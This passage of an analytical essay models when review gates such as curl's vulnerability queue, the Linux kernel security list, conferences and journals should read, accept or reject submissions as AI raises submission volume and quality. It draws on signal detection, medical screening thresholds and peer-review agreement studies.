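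With a filter whose d′ is 1.5, the best plan for 100 submissions is as follows.

| Good share of submissions | Reject unread | Read | Accept unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 58 | 22 |
| 90% | 1 | 26 | 73 |

At a base rate of 60%, about 95% of the submissions accepted unread would be good, and the reviewers could concentrate on the uncertain ones in the middle. These figures assume that submitters don't learn how to reach the unread group and exploit it, and that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the filter's. An invented vulnerability plausible enough to get past the filter is probably more likely than average to get past the reviewer too. In that case *f* among the submissions that pass is above 10%, and the gate should let fewer through.

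W. Edwards Deming set out a simpler version of the upper limit for manufacturers in his book *Out of the Crisis*. As SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains, a factory should inspect all the parts it buys if the share of faulty ones is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and none if it is below, where *k*₁ is the cost of inspecting a part and *k*₂ the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a faulty one. One television maker paid 30 cents to test each circuit, and a faulty circuit cost $30 to repair later, so the break-even share was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were faulty, so testing them all wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them.

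If the inspector never makes a mistake, the upper limit reduces to Deming's rule. With *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, the limit is 1 − *c*/*L*, so submissions should be accepted unread once the share of bad ones falls below *c*/*L*. In the example above, that would happen at 95% good instead of 89%. An imperfect reviewer should stop reading earlier, because some reviews change a correct decision to a wrong one.

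Deming's rule requires that the share of faulty parts be stable and that a final test catch any faulty part before the product leaves the department. Few gates meet these conditions. curl's confirmed rate, for example, fell by two thirds in 2025 and recovered within months. The rule also treats every part in the stream alike, whereas a gate with a useful filter can read some submissions and skip others, as in the table. But a factory that stops inspecting still samples enough parts to check that the supplier's process hasn't changed, and a gate that accepts work unread would need an audit for the same purpose.

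### What a wrong acceptance costs

The loss *L* varies more between gates than any other quantity in the formula. With the other numbers kept as in the example, the limits change as follows.

| Loss from accepting a bad submission | Reject unread | Read | Accept unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 9% | never | above 9% |
| 5 | below 16% | 16–64% | above 64% |
| 20 | below 27% | 27–89% | above 89% |
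| 100 | below 58% | 58–98% | above 98% |

Doctors make this kind of adjustment by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that a clinician may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, but wants to be nearly certain that a suspicious lung lesion is cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Accepting an ordinary bug report means that somebody looks into it. If the report is wrong, the project loses an hour or an afternoon and closes it. Maintainers can remove a bad change after merging it, but by then users may have installed it and other changes may depend on it. A journal can retract a paper, but other researchers may already have cited it or built experiments on it. A funder seldom gets much back from a project that was never going to work. A low base rate may therefore be enough to justify opening an investigation but far too low to justify merging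 code or publishing a result.

A gate that accepts submissions in stages can have a different *L* at each stage. When curl's team investigates a vulnerability report, it risks a few hours. Publishing an advisory commits the whole project and makes many of its users install an update. Publishing should therefore require more evidence than opening an investigation, and a team that holds every incoming report to the standard for publishing will leave real flaws unexamined.

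Reversing a mistake also depends on someone noticing it, and a false result in a rarely read paper can stand for years. When errors are hard to detect, *L* should include the harm that builds up before anyone finds them.

There is also a limit on how much a gate should pay for a review at any base rate. Reading is worth most where accepting unread and rejecting unread are equally good, and there its value, before subtracting its cost, is

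$$c_{\max} = (h-f)\,\frac{BL}{B+L}$$

With *B* = 10 and *L* = 20 this is 5.3 units, so a 1-unit reading is well worth doing as long as the base rate is in the right range. With *L* = 1 it is only 0.7, so no submission is worth a 1-unit reading. Bisoffi and colleagues calculated the same quantity for malaria tests. For older patients in the rainy season, the test was worth at most €0.64 but cost €0.71.

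The price of treatment also changed the best choice for their older patients. The standard drug cost €2 per treatment, and at that price the nurse should neither test nor treat. Another drug combination that had worked as well in the area cost €0.14, and with it the best choice in the rainy season was to treat everyone without testing. Review institutions can sometimes get a similar effect by making acceptance more provisional. A project might merge a new feature but leave it switched off by default, or a journal might invite a promising but doubtful paper's authors to submit a replication. Both reduce the harm done by a wrong decision without requiring a more accurate reviewer.

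### How well experts tell good work from bad

A reviewer who accepts 90% of good submissions and 10% of bad ones has a d′ of about 2.6. Reviewers may do that well on bug reports with code that reproduces the fault, but studies of peer review suggest that they do considerably worse on papers and proposals.

The best-known evidence comes from NeurIPS, the AI conference. In 2014 its organisers sent about 170 of 1,678 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 26% of them (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment at the 2021 conference, which received more than five times as many submissions. The two committees disagreed on 23% of 882 papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had accepted papers at random.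 Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The results were similar in both years, so growth alone does not seem to have made reviewing worse.

A simple model can convert these agreement figures into a rough d′. Suppose each committee's score is a paper's underlying merit plus independent error. The committees' final scores had a correlation of 0.586, so each committee's score would correlate with merit at √0.586, or about 0.77. If the good papers are the best 23% by merit, about the share the committees accepted, a committee would accept roughly 63% of them and 11% of the others, which gives a d′ of about 1.6. The model also predicts disagreement on about 22% of papers, close to the 23% observed. It probably overstates the reviewers' accuracy, because two committees that share a liking for fashionable topics or fluent prose will agree more often without being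 more accurate.

If reviewers accept 63% of good papers and 11% of weak ones, instead of 90% and 10%, reading is worthwhile only when about 38–78% of submissions are good, a narrower range than the earlier 27–89%. A conference where 23% of submissions are good would then do better to reject everything unread. That is absurd, and it suggests that *L* = 20 is too high for a conference paper. Reading is worthwhile there only if the harm from accepting a weak paper is less than about half the benefit of accepting a good one. That seems plausible, since a mediocre poster does little harm.

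Not every disagreement is a serious error either. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers about the 203 papers on which committees had disagreed, and received answers on 99. In 48% of the responses, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. Treating every miss as equally harmful exaggerates the damage at gates where quality varies by degree, because accepting or rejecting a borderline paper makes little difference.

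A stricter cutoff also makes the choice of papers more arbitrary. If NeurIPS had accepted 34% of the papers in the experiment, a second committee would have rejected about 43% of those chosen. At the actual rate of 23%, it rejected 51%. At 16% it would have rejected 63%, and for the 3% chosen for prominent presentations the figure was 89%. Some disagreement is unavoidable when acceptances are rare, but the committees' advantage over random choice also fell, from 35% at the actual rate to 8% for the prominent papers. If submissions multiply and a conference keeps the same number of places, its choices become more arbitrary, even if the reviewers and the average quality of the papers stay the same.

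Individually, grant reviewers are even less consistent. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, rather than from differences between reviewers or chance. Reliability was 0.18 to 0.29 for a single reviewer and 0.50 to 0.65 for the average of a panel. Three of the funders had four or five reviewers per application and would have needed 8 to 14 to reach 0.75, which researchers commonly call good. Under the same model and success rate as for NeurIPS, a single reviewer would have a d′ of about 0.75 to 1 and a panel about 1.4 to 1.7.

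Replacing a few bad reviewers would not help much, because only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable habits of individual reviewers. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, which Hesselberg and colleagues had not expected. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* also found that expertise did not improve agreement about which applications deserved funding. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82% of the weaker applications and only 33 to 35% of the best ones, whether their expertise was high or low. Part of that gap arises because the best group is small and close to the funding line. The gap would still matter to an institution that receives mostly competent submissions, because its reviewers would spend less of their effort rejecting obvious failures and more of it choosing among good proposals.

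The Norwegian figures also show that reliability depends on how much the applications differ. The Foundation Dam's reviewers were closest together on the seven-point scale, but its reliability was the lowest because the applications' scores were close together too. If AI help makes proposals more alike, reliability could fall in the same way even if the reviewers don't change.

More encouragingly, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports high agreement among the experts who assessed applications to a large European research programme. Usually three experts assessed each proposal, and they agreed both in their independent assessments and after they met. Strong competition and the generally high quality of the proposals may explain part of this agreement. Funders differ enough that an institution should measure its own reviewers before borrowing a d′ from another. It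 can do this with little extra work by occasionally sending the same submission to two reviewers.

### Costs that are hard to state

Nobody can say with confidence how much harm a missed vulnerability or a false published result does, yet the best cutoff, and whether to read at all, depend heavily on that estimate. In a study of malaria treatment, Bisoffi and colleagues valued a death averted at between €525 and €3,150. As the value rose, the probability of malaria at which to treat a young child when no test was available fell from 5.4% to 1.1%. For older patients, the standard drug was never worth giving at the lower value, but at the higher value it was worth giving when malaria was more likely than not.

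Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, think few clinicians use Pauker and Kassirer's method because it requires them to put a value on everything in advance. They reverse the calculation, starting with the probability *p*, working out (1 − *p*)/*p*, and asking whether failing to act would be at least that many times worse than acting unnecessarily. For a patient with a 20% chance of disease, the ratio is 4. In one of their cases, a healthy woman has bacteria in her urine and about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, which gives a ratio of about 16. They doubt that going without antibiotics is 16 times worse than taking them needlessly, so they recommend waiting.

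A maintainer can use the same question to decide whether to read reports at all. When 5% of reports are good, reading an average one is worthwhile only if ignoring a real flaw is at least 19 times as bad as wasting time on a false report. The ratio falls to about 6 when 15% are good and to two thirds when 60% are, so at 60% a maintainer who thinks the two errors are equally bad should read everything. The maintainers of a library that runs on billions of devices could reasonably read reports even when only 5% are good, while those of a hobby project could reasonably ignore them at 15%.

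Nixon and colleagues suggest comparing the consequences of each decision one kind at a time, starting with the most important, and stopping if they all favour the same decision. For a vulnerability report, the harm to users is usually a reason to read it and the strain on volunteers a reason not to. The method can't settle that conflict, because the harm and the strain fall on different people, but it narrows the argument to a single number that both sides can discuss.

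### When polish stops being evidence

The analysis so far treats d′ as fixed while the base rate changes, but AI can change both. AI can lower d′ when a quick filter relies on signs of care that AI now supplies, such as clear structure, correct terminology and confident prose.

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured the complexity of writing in three large preprint collections by the length of sentences and words, and used later publication in a journal or conference as a rough sign of quality. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers their detector classed as human-written, but a worse chance among those it classed as AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference. Giving credit for sophisticated prose therefore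 helps an editor judge some manuscripts and misleads them about others, and the editor usually can't tell which are which. The data end in June 2024, and current models may have changed the pattern.

AI help can make judging harder or easier, depending on who gains most from it. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026), job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote pitches with and without ChatGPT, and employers and investors judged the writers' expertise. With ChatGPT the pitches were better but more alike, and the judges' errors rose by 4 to 9%. But accuracy improved for writers from non-English-speaking countries, because ChatGPT helped the experts among them more than the non-experts. So d′ falls if AI mainly lets weak submitters imitate strong ones, and rises if it mainly removes a language barrier that had hidden good work.

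The losses could be larger if written evidence became worthless. Galdin and Silbert (2025) simulated that case in *Making Talk Cheap*, using data from the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, and most review institutions also have other evidence.

Automating the filter doesn't necessarily restore its d′. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) rewrote research papers to sound more or less confident without changing the scientific content, and found that AI reviewers systematically favoured the confident versions.

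Halving a filter's discriminability changes the best policy a great deal. Suppose d′ falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and a miss is still five times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 5%, the filter with the best cutoff passes only 8% of the good submissions, down from 44%. At 60%, it passes practically all of the good submissions and 99% of the bad ones, so it filters out almost nothing. The best policy with a weak filter is therefore close to Deming's all or nothing, and the quick look at each submission is hardly worth the time. If the base rate rises while d′ falls, as can happen when the same tools improve both the work and its presentation, both changes favor reading everything.

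A gate without the capacity to read every submission would need other evidence to choose by. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) analyses an employer with a fixed number of places who sees each applicant's record and materials the applicant can polish. Strong materials may come from a good applicant or from a middling one who finds polishing easy. As applicants with similar records differ more in how easily they can polish, the extra value of the materials shrinks towards zero under any selection rule, including rules that use lotteries, and the best rule approaches selecting on the record alone. A little value remains as long as the differences are finite. A simple scheme captures nearly all of it by admitting applicants with strong records directly and giving some of the others the option to qualify through their materials.

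The result assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at polishing is unrelated to quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge studies that don't fit this assumption, in which AI helps weaker writers and applicants most. The result also concerns materials that people can inflate, which fits grant proposals better than bug reports. AI has made it easy to write code that triggers a flaw, but the code works only if the flaw exists. A maintainer can therefore confirm the flaw by running the code, however well or badly the submitter writes, but still has to judge how serious it is.

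## Submissions that are correct but minor or duplicated

Code that triggers a flaw proves that the flaw exists, but not that anyone needs to act on it. Once most submissions are correct, most of a maintainer's work is deciding which flaws need action.

The formulas in the previous section gave every good submission the same value. In the worked example, accepting a good submission was worth 10 units, and a full review, which cost 1 unit, was worth at most 5.3. If accepting a good submission is worth only 1 unit, a full review is worth at most about 0.76, so it costs more than it is worth at any base rate.

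### Forty-five findings from one scan

At the end of October 2026, the curl maintainer Max Dymond enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service. It uses Mythos and other Claude models to look for vulnerabilities and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes (Gooding, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*). The first email reached curl on November 5 and listed 45 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's analysis rated one MEDIUM and the other 44 LOW, on a scale that goes up to HIGH and CRITICAL. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg published the results two weeks later.

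The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities and rated all five LOW, including the one Anthropic had rated MEDIUM. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last finding had the facts backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

A perfect test of correctness would therefore have saved the team four assessments, compared with 40 for a perfect test of importance. The team confirmed 11% of the reports as vulnerabilities, which was below curl's average for 2026, partly because the project had just become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg said the reports were of high quality but far too often described bugs as vulnerabilities. He added that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

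The 36 bugs were still real defects that took effort to fix. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the reported bugs were still waiting. Users normally report a bug because curl did something they didn't expect, but many of these faults were theoretical and no user had ever run into them.

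But the team can't safely discount everything the scanner finds. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used it to find a flaw in curl's upload handling that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours, rated its severity HIGH and released the next version two weeks early. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely but still called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time.

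### Overdiagnosis in cancer screening

Doctors have faced a similar problem in cancer screening for decades. *Overdiagnosis* means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm. The diagnosis is correct, but the cancer would have stopped growing, or grown so slowly that the patient died of something else first. Screening finds a disproportionate number of such cancers because a slow tumour spends years at a size that a scan can detect, while a fast one may appear and cause symptoms between two scans.

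Nobody can identify which patients were overdiagnosed. Doctors treat nearly everyone they diagnose, and a patient who never needed treatment looks like one whom it saved. Researchers can estimate the number in a group by comparing screened and unscreened people in a randomised trial. At first the screened group has more cancers, because screening brings diagnoses forward. After screening stops, the other group should catch up as its cancers begin to cause symptoms. Any excess that remains after many years is overdiagnosis.

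In 2012 an independent panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot applied this method to breast screening in the UK, using three trials that had not screened their control groups at the end. For every 10,000 women invited to screening for 20 years from the age of 50, the panel estimated that doctors would diagnose 681 cancers, 129 of which would never have caused harm, and that screening would prevent 43 deaths. The panel thought the programme worth continuing even though it overdiagnosed three women for each life saved. The 129 cases are 19% of the cancers diagnosed during the screening years but only 11% of those diagnosed over the whole follow-up. Other researchers' estimates range from a few per cent to about half, partly because they use different denominators and follow-up periods.

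Medical screening programmes responded by changing how they handle small findings. The main American trial of lung cancer screening followed up nodules of 4 millimetres or more, and the American College of Radiology later set the threshold at 6. When researchers applied the new rule to the trial's first scans, the share of people without cancer who had a false alarm fell from about 27% to 13%, but the share of cancers detected also fell, from about 94% to 85%. In England, women aged 25 to 49 who test negative for HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, have been invited for cervical screening every five years instead of every three since July 2025.

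Many doctors now monitor low-risk prostate tumours and treat them only if they progress. In a British trial, 1,643 men with localised cancer received surgery, radiotherapy or regular monitoring. After 15 years, about 3% had died of the disease, with little difference between the groups. But the cancer had spread in about 9% of the monitored men, compared with about 5% of those who had surgery or radiotherapy.

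Like medical screening, an AI scan of source code finds problems before they cause symptoms, and treating them takes work. Stenberg estimates that libcurl has around thirty billion installations, so every CVE that curl publishes sends security teams all over the world to check and update their software, which protects nobody if the flaw would never have affected anyone.

The comparison has limits. Repairing a line of code is usually much easier than removing a tumour, so a project can fix minor bugs without publishing an advisory for each. Attackers also search for flaws and can combine several weak ones, so it is harder to be confident that a flaw will never cause harm.

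### curl's stricter rules and public reports

curl's stricter standard for LOW vulnerabilities is a higher threshold for action, like the new lung screening rule. Stenberg wrote that AI models now construct strange sequences of operations or combinations of options that real applications are very unlikely to use. Others produce a failure that occurs every time, so any developer would notice it at once. The team increasingly gives such reports a severity of NONE, which means that it fixes the bug but publishes no CVE.

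The curl project can't simply stop issuing CVEs for vulnerabilities it rates LOW, although its maintainers discussed doing so. It has the authority to assign CVEs for its own flaws, but a reporter can appeal a refusal, and if the flaw is a real vulnerability, somebody else will assign one.

Stenberg's blog, in the security section of daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, describes a case that tested how minor a bug can be and still get a CVE. A reporter had found that curl could wrongly accept a site's security certificate if the site's name began with a dot. The internet's name system doesn't allow such names, so an attack would need a specially configured computer as well as an impostor site. curl fixed the bug in December 2025 but refused to issue a CVE. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl to explain its decision in February, May and June 2026, then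 agreed with the refusal on June 24. Defending this one decision under the stricter standard took curl more than four months.

Since October 26, 2026, curl has also asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities as public GitHub issues and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones privately on HackerOne. Researchers who are unsure can still report privately, and the team will tell them which route to use. The change covers most of the queue, since over the past few years the team could quickly rate more than 90% of submissions as below HIGH.

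Anyone can now comment on a report's severity, propose a fix or help write the advisory. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but he hopes more people will share the work. He also wants more scrutiny before a release, because researchers with AI tools now examine every published fix for mistakes and similar flaws nearby. The public discussion comes weeks before the full CVE entry, which curl publishes on the day it releases the fix.

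Stenberg acknowledges that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. He sees no way around this, so he limits the policy to less serious flaws. Someone might also post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but he thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate what they have found. It could still happen, since he also notes that AI tools are bad at judging severity.

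### Duplicate reports

A correct and serious report can still be worth very little if someone else has already sent it. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication" on the private security list, caused by different people running the same tools. In his announcement, reprinted in GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great* (2026), he describes people spending all their time forwarding reports or replying that a fix had gone in a week or a month earlier. The list's privacy made this worse because reporters could not see what others had already submitted, as Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* explains.

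The value of another report falls quickly as more people scan the same code. Suppose ten people use the same tool, and each scan has a 40% chance of finding a particular bug. The project can expect four reports of it, and the chance that at least one person finds it is over 99%. The first scan has a 40% chance of finding the bug, but the tenth has only a 0.4% chance of being the first to find it. About three quarters of the reports are duplicates, even though all of them are correct. This assumes the scans are independent. If they tend to find the same bugs, later scans add even less.

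A second report of a bug shows that it is easy to find, so an attacker may find it too. That can be a reason to fix the bug sooner, but a maintainer only needs to count the duplicate, not analyse it again. Checking for duplicates before full review would save most of the time spent on repeat analysis.

Using a different tool can be much more productive than repeating a scan. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026), by Fort, whose company Aisle sells a competing scanner, describes an example. On August 24, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's tool had also found nothing. Aisle then ran its own system, and by the next day Stenberg was comparing its 29 reports with none from Mythos. Fort says that run found six vulnerabilities. He has an interest in the story, but Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits the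 company with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or individual has found. An empty result from one scanner is therefore weak evidence that the code has no flaws.

### What Linux counts as a security bug

The kernel's developers tried to settle which bugs are important before reports arrive. Tarreau drafted new instructions in April 2026, and the project adopted them on May 15. *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/threat-model.rst* (2026) records that Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, wanted them published quickly "on the theory that some of the bug reporters might actually read" them.

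*Security bugs*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, reserves the private security list for urgent bugs that give an attacker a power they should not have on a correctly configured production system. The bug must also be easy to exploit and pose an imminent threat to many users. If nobody can reproduce a bug, the developers do not treat it as a security bug.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, another page of the Linux kernel documentation, lists problems that do not qualify as security bugs. They include faults that appear only in debugging features, actions by users who already have the necessary privileges, and attacks that need laboratory conditions, such as building a complete keyboard emulator to recover seven bytes of leftover memory. Developers still want to hear about most of these problems, but they handle them as ordinary bugs.

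Lists like this still require judgement. In the discussion of Tarreau's text, Askar Safin pointed out that the threat model promises users a fair share of the computer's resources, so a reader could take any unfairness in scheduling for a security bug. Kroah-Hartman told him to use his best judgement. The instructions also tell people who are unsure to report privately, because the team would rather read a borderline report than miss a real vulnerability.

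The developers ask that reports relying on AI be in plain text, start with a short summary, and give facts rather than speculation about what an attacker could do. They also want a tested reproducer and, if possible, a tested fix, and warn that they may ignore reports that fall short. Reporters should also consider whether anyone still uses the code. A file that has a single maintainer and hasn't changed in over a year probably has very few users, and a minor fault in it isn't worth the maintainer's time.

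Under the most contentious rule, people must treat any bug they find with AI as public. Tarreau's first draft did not include it. Torvalds proposed it in May, arguing that a bug someone can find with ordinary AI tools is not secret. Kroah-Hartman agreed after weeks of duplicate reports. According to the adopted text, several researchers often find such a bug on the same day. Reporters should still keep the reproducer private and give it to maintainers who ask.

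Joshua Peisach objected in the discussion of Tarreau's patch that being able to find a bug is different from knowing about it, and that a public report may draw attention to a flaw very few people knew of. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains a finite number of bugs. The duplicates support Torvalds's position for bugs that common tools find readily, while Aisle's results in curl support Peisach's for bugs that only one tool finds. The kernel's rule treats both kinds the same. curl instead decides by severity, so it keeps a HIGH flaw private even if AI found it.

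### Flawed and marginal papers

A journal editor can receive papers that are correct but add almost nothing. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experiment in which 936 AI agents produced 936 studies. In blind comparisons, the agents' work scored higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour but lower for novelty and significance.

Bichler and Gopal build a mathematical model of a journal that receives genuine papers, *flawed* papers with false or mistaken results, and *marginal* papers, which are valid and well presented but insignificant. An AI validity check can remove some of the flawed papers but not the marginal ones, because they contain no errors. Removing those requires significance triage, a separate filter for importance. Human reviewers read whatever is left and sometimes endorse a bad paper by mistake. Readers judge the journal's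 credibility by the share of endorsed papers that are genuine.

Bichler and Gopal compare the value of a small improvement in each filter. For reducing delay, the value of better triage relative to a better validity check is

$$\frac{N_m}{N_f}\times\frac{1+\eta_m}{1+\eta_f}$$

Here *N*ₘ and *N*f are the numbers of marginal and flawed submissions. Each η measures how strongly submissions of that kind decline when their chance of passing the filter falls. If a journal receives five marginal papers for every flawed one and both kinds respond equally, improving triage is worth five times as much. For credibility, the ratio also depends on how often reviewers endorse each kind by mistake, so triage adds little if reviewers already recognise marginal papers reliably.

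The table applies the model to 100 submissions, of which 40 are genuine, 10 flawed and 50 marginal. It assumes that reviewers endorse flawed papers as often as genuine ones, and marginal papers a fifth as often.

| Filter before human review | Papers to read | Genuine share of endorsed papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 67% |
| Validity check that removes 80% of flawed papers | 92 | 77% |
| Triage that removes 80% of marginal papers | 60 | 77% |
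| The same triage, but it also removes half of the genuine papers | 40 | 63% |

The two accurate filters improve credibility equally, but triage saves five times as much reading. The last row has the shortest queue but the worst result. Triage improves credibility only if it removes a larger proportion of the bad papers that reviewers would endorse than of the genuine ones.

The main question is therefore whether a journal could build an accurate triage system, and Bichler and Gopal's main analysis assumes one that makes no mistakes. Importance appears harder to judge than correctness. Bichler and Gopal cite a pilot that scored quality and impact separately, in which reviewers agreed more about quality. The conference and grant reviewers in the previous section also often disagreed about which competent work should be accepted or funded.

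In the model, authors also divide their effort between substance and presentation, and Bichler and Gopal ask whether a journal encourages more substantive work than a platform that only checks validity. Judged only by substantive effort, the journal does better when the weight reviewers give to presentation, relative to substance, is below κ/ρ, where κ is the cost of presentation and ρ measures how much it competes with substance for the author's time. As AI makes polish easier, κ falls, so a journal can begin to encourage less substantive work than the platform even if its reviewers' behaviour doesn't change.

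Reviewers don't necessarily correct for this. More capable authors tend to produce better substance and presentation, so polish remains informative among genuine papers, and the model's reviewers may give it even more weight as it takes less effort to produce. In one numerical example, a journal draws out about 6% more substantive effort than the platform, but 2% less once the effort required for presentation falls by another fifth. Bichler and Gopal stress that such a reversal requires polish to take far less effort than substance. They recommend that reviewers describe a paper's contribution and evidence before recommending a decision. If marginal papers are common and more polished than genuine ones, though, it can be better to let reviewers penalise polish.

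Mistaken endorsements can also drive good authors away. In another example, reviewers can't tell marginal papers from genuine ones. When there are 10% as many marginal papers as potential genuine ones, 97% of genuine authors still submit. At 40%, 73% do. Just above 68%, the 29% who still submit all leave at once, because the journal's endorsement is no longer worth the wait. Reducing the number of marginal papers afterwards doesn't by itself bring them back, since each author would return only if enough others did.

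These results come from a model whose assumptions about authors and reviewers remain largely untested. However, Bichler and Gopal examined 150,634 reviews from ICLR, a leading AI conference. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers who gave a paper a higher presentation score tended to give it a higher overall rating than other reviewers of the same paper who gave it equal scores for soundness and contribution. This association was about 40% as strong as the one between contribution scores and overall ratings. Part of it may be justified, because clear writing helps reviewers assess the evidence.

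Longer queues can also make a journal look better than it is. In the model, the least capable genuine authors leave first as delays grow, so the average quality of genuine papers rises while the total amount of substantive research falls. Bichler and Gopal therefore advise editors to track how many genuine authors still submit and how many poor papers the journal endorses, instead of relying on the average quality of what it publishes.

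## Why filters lag behind a change in quality, and what it costs

The best cutoff depends on what share of current submissions are good, but reviewers mostly judge that share from submissions they have already handled, so their estimate is always somewhat out of date. Psychologists have measured this lag, mainly by having people search X-ray images of luggage for weapons and changing how often a weapon appears.

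### How fast reviewers adjust

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people often miss rare targets. They asked untrained volunteers to search noisy images for an object, much as a baggage screener would. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

In *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011) ran a similar experiment in which 15 volunteers each searched 900 simulated bags for guns and knives and learned after every bag whether they had been right. They missed 15% of the weapons when 6% of bags contained one, 6% when half did, and 2% when 94% did. Their d′, which measures how well they could tell bags with weapons from bags without, was 3.6 at both the lowest and the highest rate,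 so only their cutoff for reporting a weapon had moved. They also gave up sooner when weapons were rare, spending 1.2 seconds on a bag without one, compared with 2.7 seconds when weapons were common.

Reviewers look for good submissions much as baggage screeners look for weapons. A reviewer who seldom sees good work will miss more of it and spend less time looking. Up to a point this is sensible, because the cutoff formula also gives a stricter cutoff when good submissions are rare. It becomes a mistake when the share of good submissions changes and the reviewer's cutoff stays the same.

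The shift in cutoff is well established. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards a stricter cutoff when targets were rare, with no reliable change in d′. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably too high.

Researchers disagree more about the cause. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are hasty answers, which people can easily avoid if they are allowed to correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and blamed lapses of attention. Either explanation could apply to a maintainer who has spent months closing worthless reports and now skims everything. That maintainer's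 d′ may have fallen too, in which case a better cutoff would solve only part of the problem.

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, measured this lag in volunteers searching bags for weapons. They gradually lowered the share of bags with a weapon from 100% to zero over 500 bags, then raised it back over the next 500. The volunteers' cutoffs and error rates trailed the true share in both directions, so their performance at a given share depended on whether it was falling or rising. From the size of the lag, Wolfe and Van Wert estimated that people judge the share from about the last four dozen bags.

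Other experiments suggest a shorter memory. Brown and Steyvers found that people took about 14 trials to adjust when a task switched between easy and difficult conditions. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019) asked 11 people to sort tilted ellipses into two overlapping categories (d′ of about 1.5). Every 80 to 120 trials, the share belonging to the first category changed without warning to another value between 20% and 80%. Participants learned the correct category after each answer.

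In the simplest model that fitted their behaviour well, people keep a running average of recent cases, in which a case loses most of its weight after about four or five more cases, and then pull that average towards even odds. In the version of the task where people simply named the category, the running average had a weight of 58% and even odds had 42%. Someone who had seen a steady 80% would therefore act as if the share were about 67%, and would move the cutoff only about half as far as they should.

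Even the longest of these estimates is short for a review institution. Four dozen reports would take about seven months to arrive at curl's old pace of seven a month, but less than seven weeks at its May 2026 pace. Real reviewers probably adjust more slowly than this, because a laboratory volunteer learns the right answer within a second, while a maintainer may need days to establish it. But a lag of a year or more is hard to explain by slow individual memory alone.

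Telling reviewers about a change may not help much either. In a second experiment, Ishibashi and Kita's team gave volunteers accurate information about the chance that the next bag contained a weapon. This had a modest effect on how long they searched, but it couldn't account for the full effect of the changing share of bags with weapons. Ishibashi and colleagues also describe experiments by Lau and Huang in which miss rates depended on the share of targets people had already encountered and were unaffected by reliable cues about what came next. If reviewers behave the same way, an editor's announcement that AI submissions have improved will do less than letting reviewers handle some good ones.

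### How feedback changes the direction of the error

The luggage volunteers learned whether each of their answers was right, but a reviewer at a quick filter learns this only for the submissions that pass. That difference can change which mistake the reviewer makes.

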